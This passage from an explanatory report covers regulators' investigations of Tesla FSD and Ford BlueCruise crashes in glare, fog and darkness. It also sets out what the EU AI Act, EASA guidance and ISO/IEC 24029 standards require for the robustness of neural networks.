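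Some of the missing figures may come from Tesla's response to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2. NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility and alert the driver. The letter limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. The investigation therefore concerns visibility problems that remain after automatic correction.

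NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated August 6, gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions, including those about the details of each crash and the tests of photon counting. The answer to the question about detection distances was still due on August 12, the original date. No recall or closure of the investigation appears to have followed.

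### Official findings on Ford at night

Two cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system, were involved in fatal crashes in 2024. According to NHTSA, each was travelling at over 70 mph at night when it hit a stationary vehicle. Automotive Dive, a trade publication, quotes the agency's view that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and in night-time lighting "appear to be factors". Because speed may also have contributed, darkness at the scene is not enough to attribute the crashes to the image.

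Speed is part of that finding, and Automotive Dive also reports that Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to inhibit responses at 62 mph and above. Such a limit could prevent braking even when the camera's picture is good enough. In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), NHTSA told Ford that it knew of four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from the regulator, concluded that the drivers relied too much on the automation and that this contributed to both crashes (NTSB, 2026). Night-time lighting therefore appears to be one of several factors, and the findings do not isolate the effect of a darker image.

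### What laws and standards ask for

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance. The Act does not require mathematical proof or set a minimum percentage for blur or brightness. These requirements do not apply directly to AI safety components in cars and aircraft, which fall under separate EU vehicle and aviation laws.

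Proof has a larger role in aviation guidance. Elboher and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects formal verification to be a likely "means of compliance", an accepted way of showing that a system meets a rule. This is weaker than an obligation to prove robustness. EASA also acknowledges that current methods handle only limited network sizes and kinds of property, and in its plan for AI it calls for more general guarantees of a network's stability. Durand and colleagues go further and write that systems in regulated fields require formal guarantees under foreseeable operating conditions. This overstates the legal requirements, at least those of the AI Act.

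The ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards covers the robustness of neural networks. One part describes how to use formal methods, and an earlier part also includes statistical and empirical methods. The series helps engineers choose and document a method but does not require proof.

In the United States, the NTSB responded to the Ford crashes by calling for standardized performance requirements for automated vehicle technology. A requirement for glare or darkness could specify the distance at which a system must detect a stopped car, or the time by which it must warn the driver. Testers can measure both on a track with a real camera. Verification on altered image files could help search for failures between the tested conditions, but it would not measure braking distance or the driver's response.
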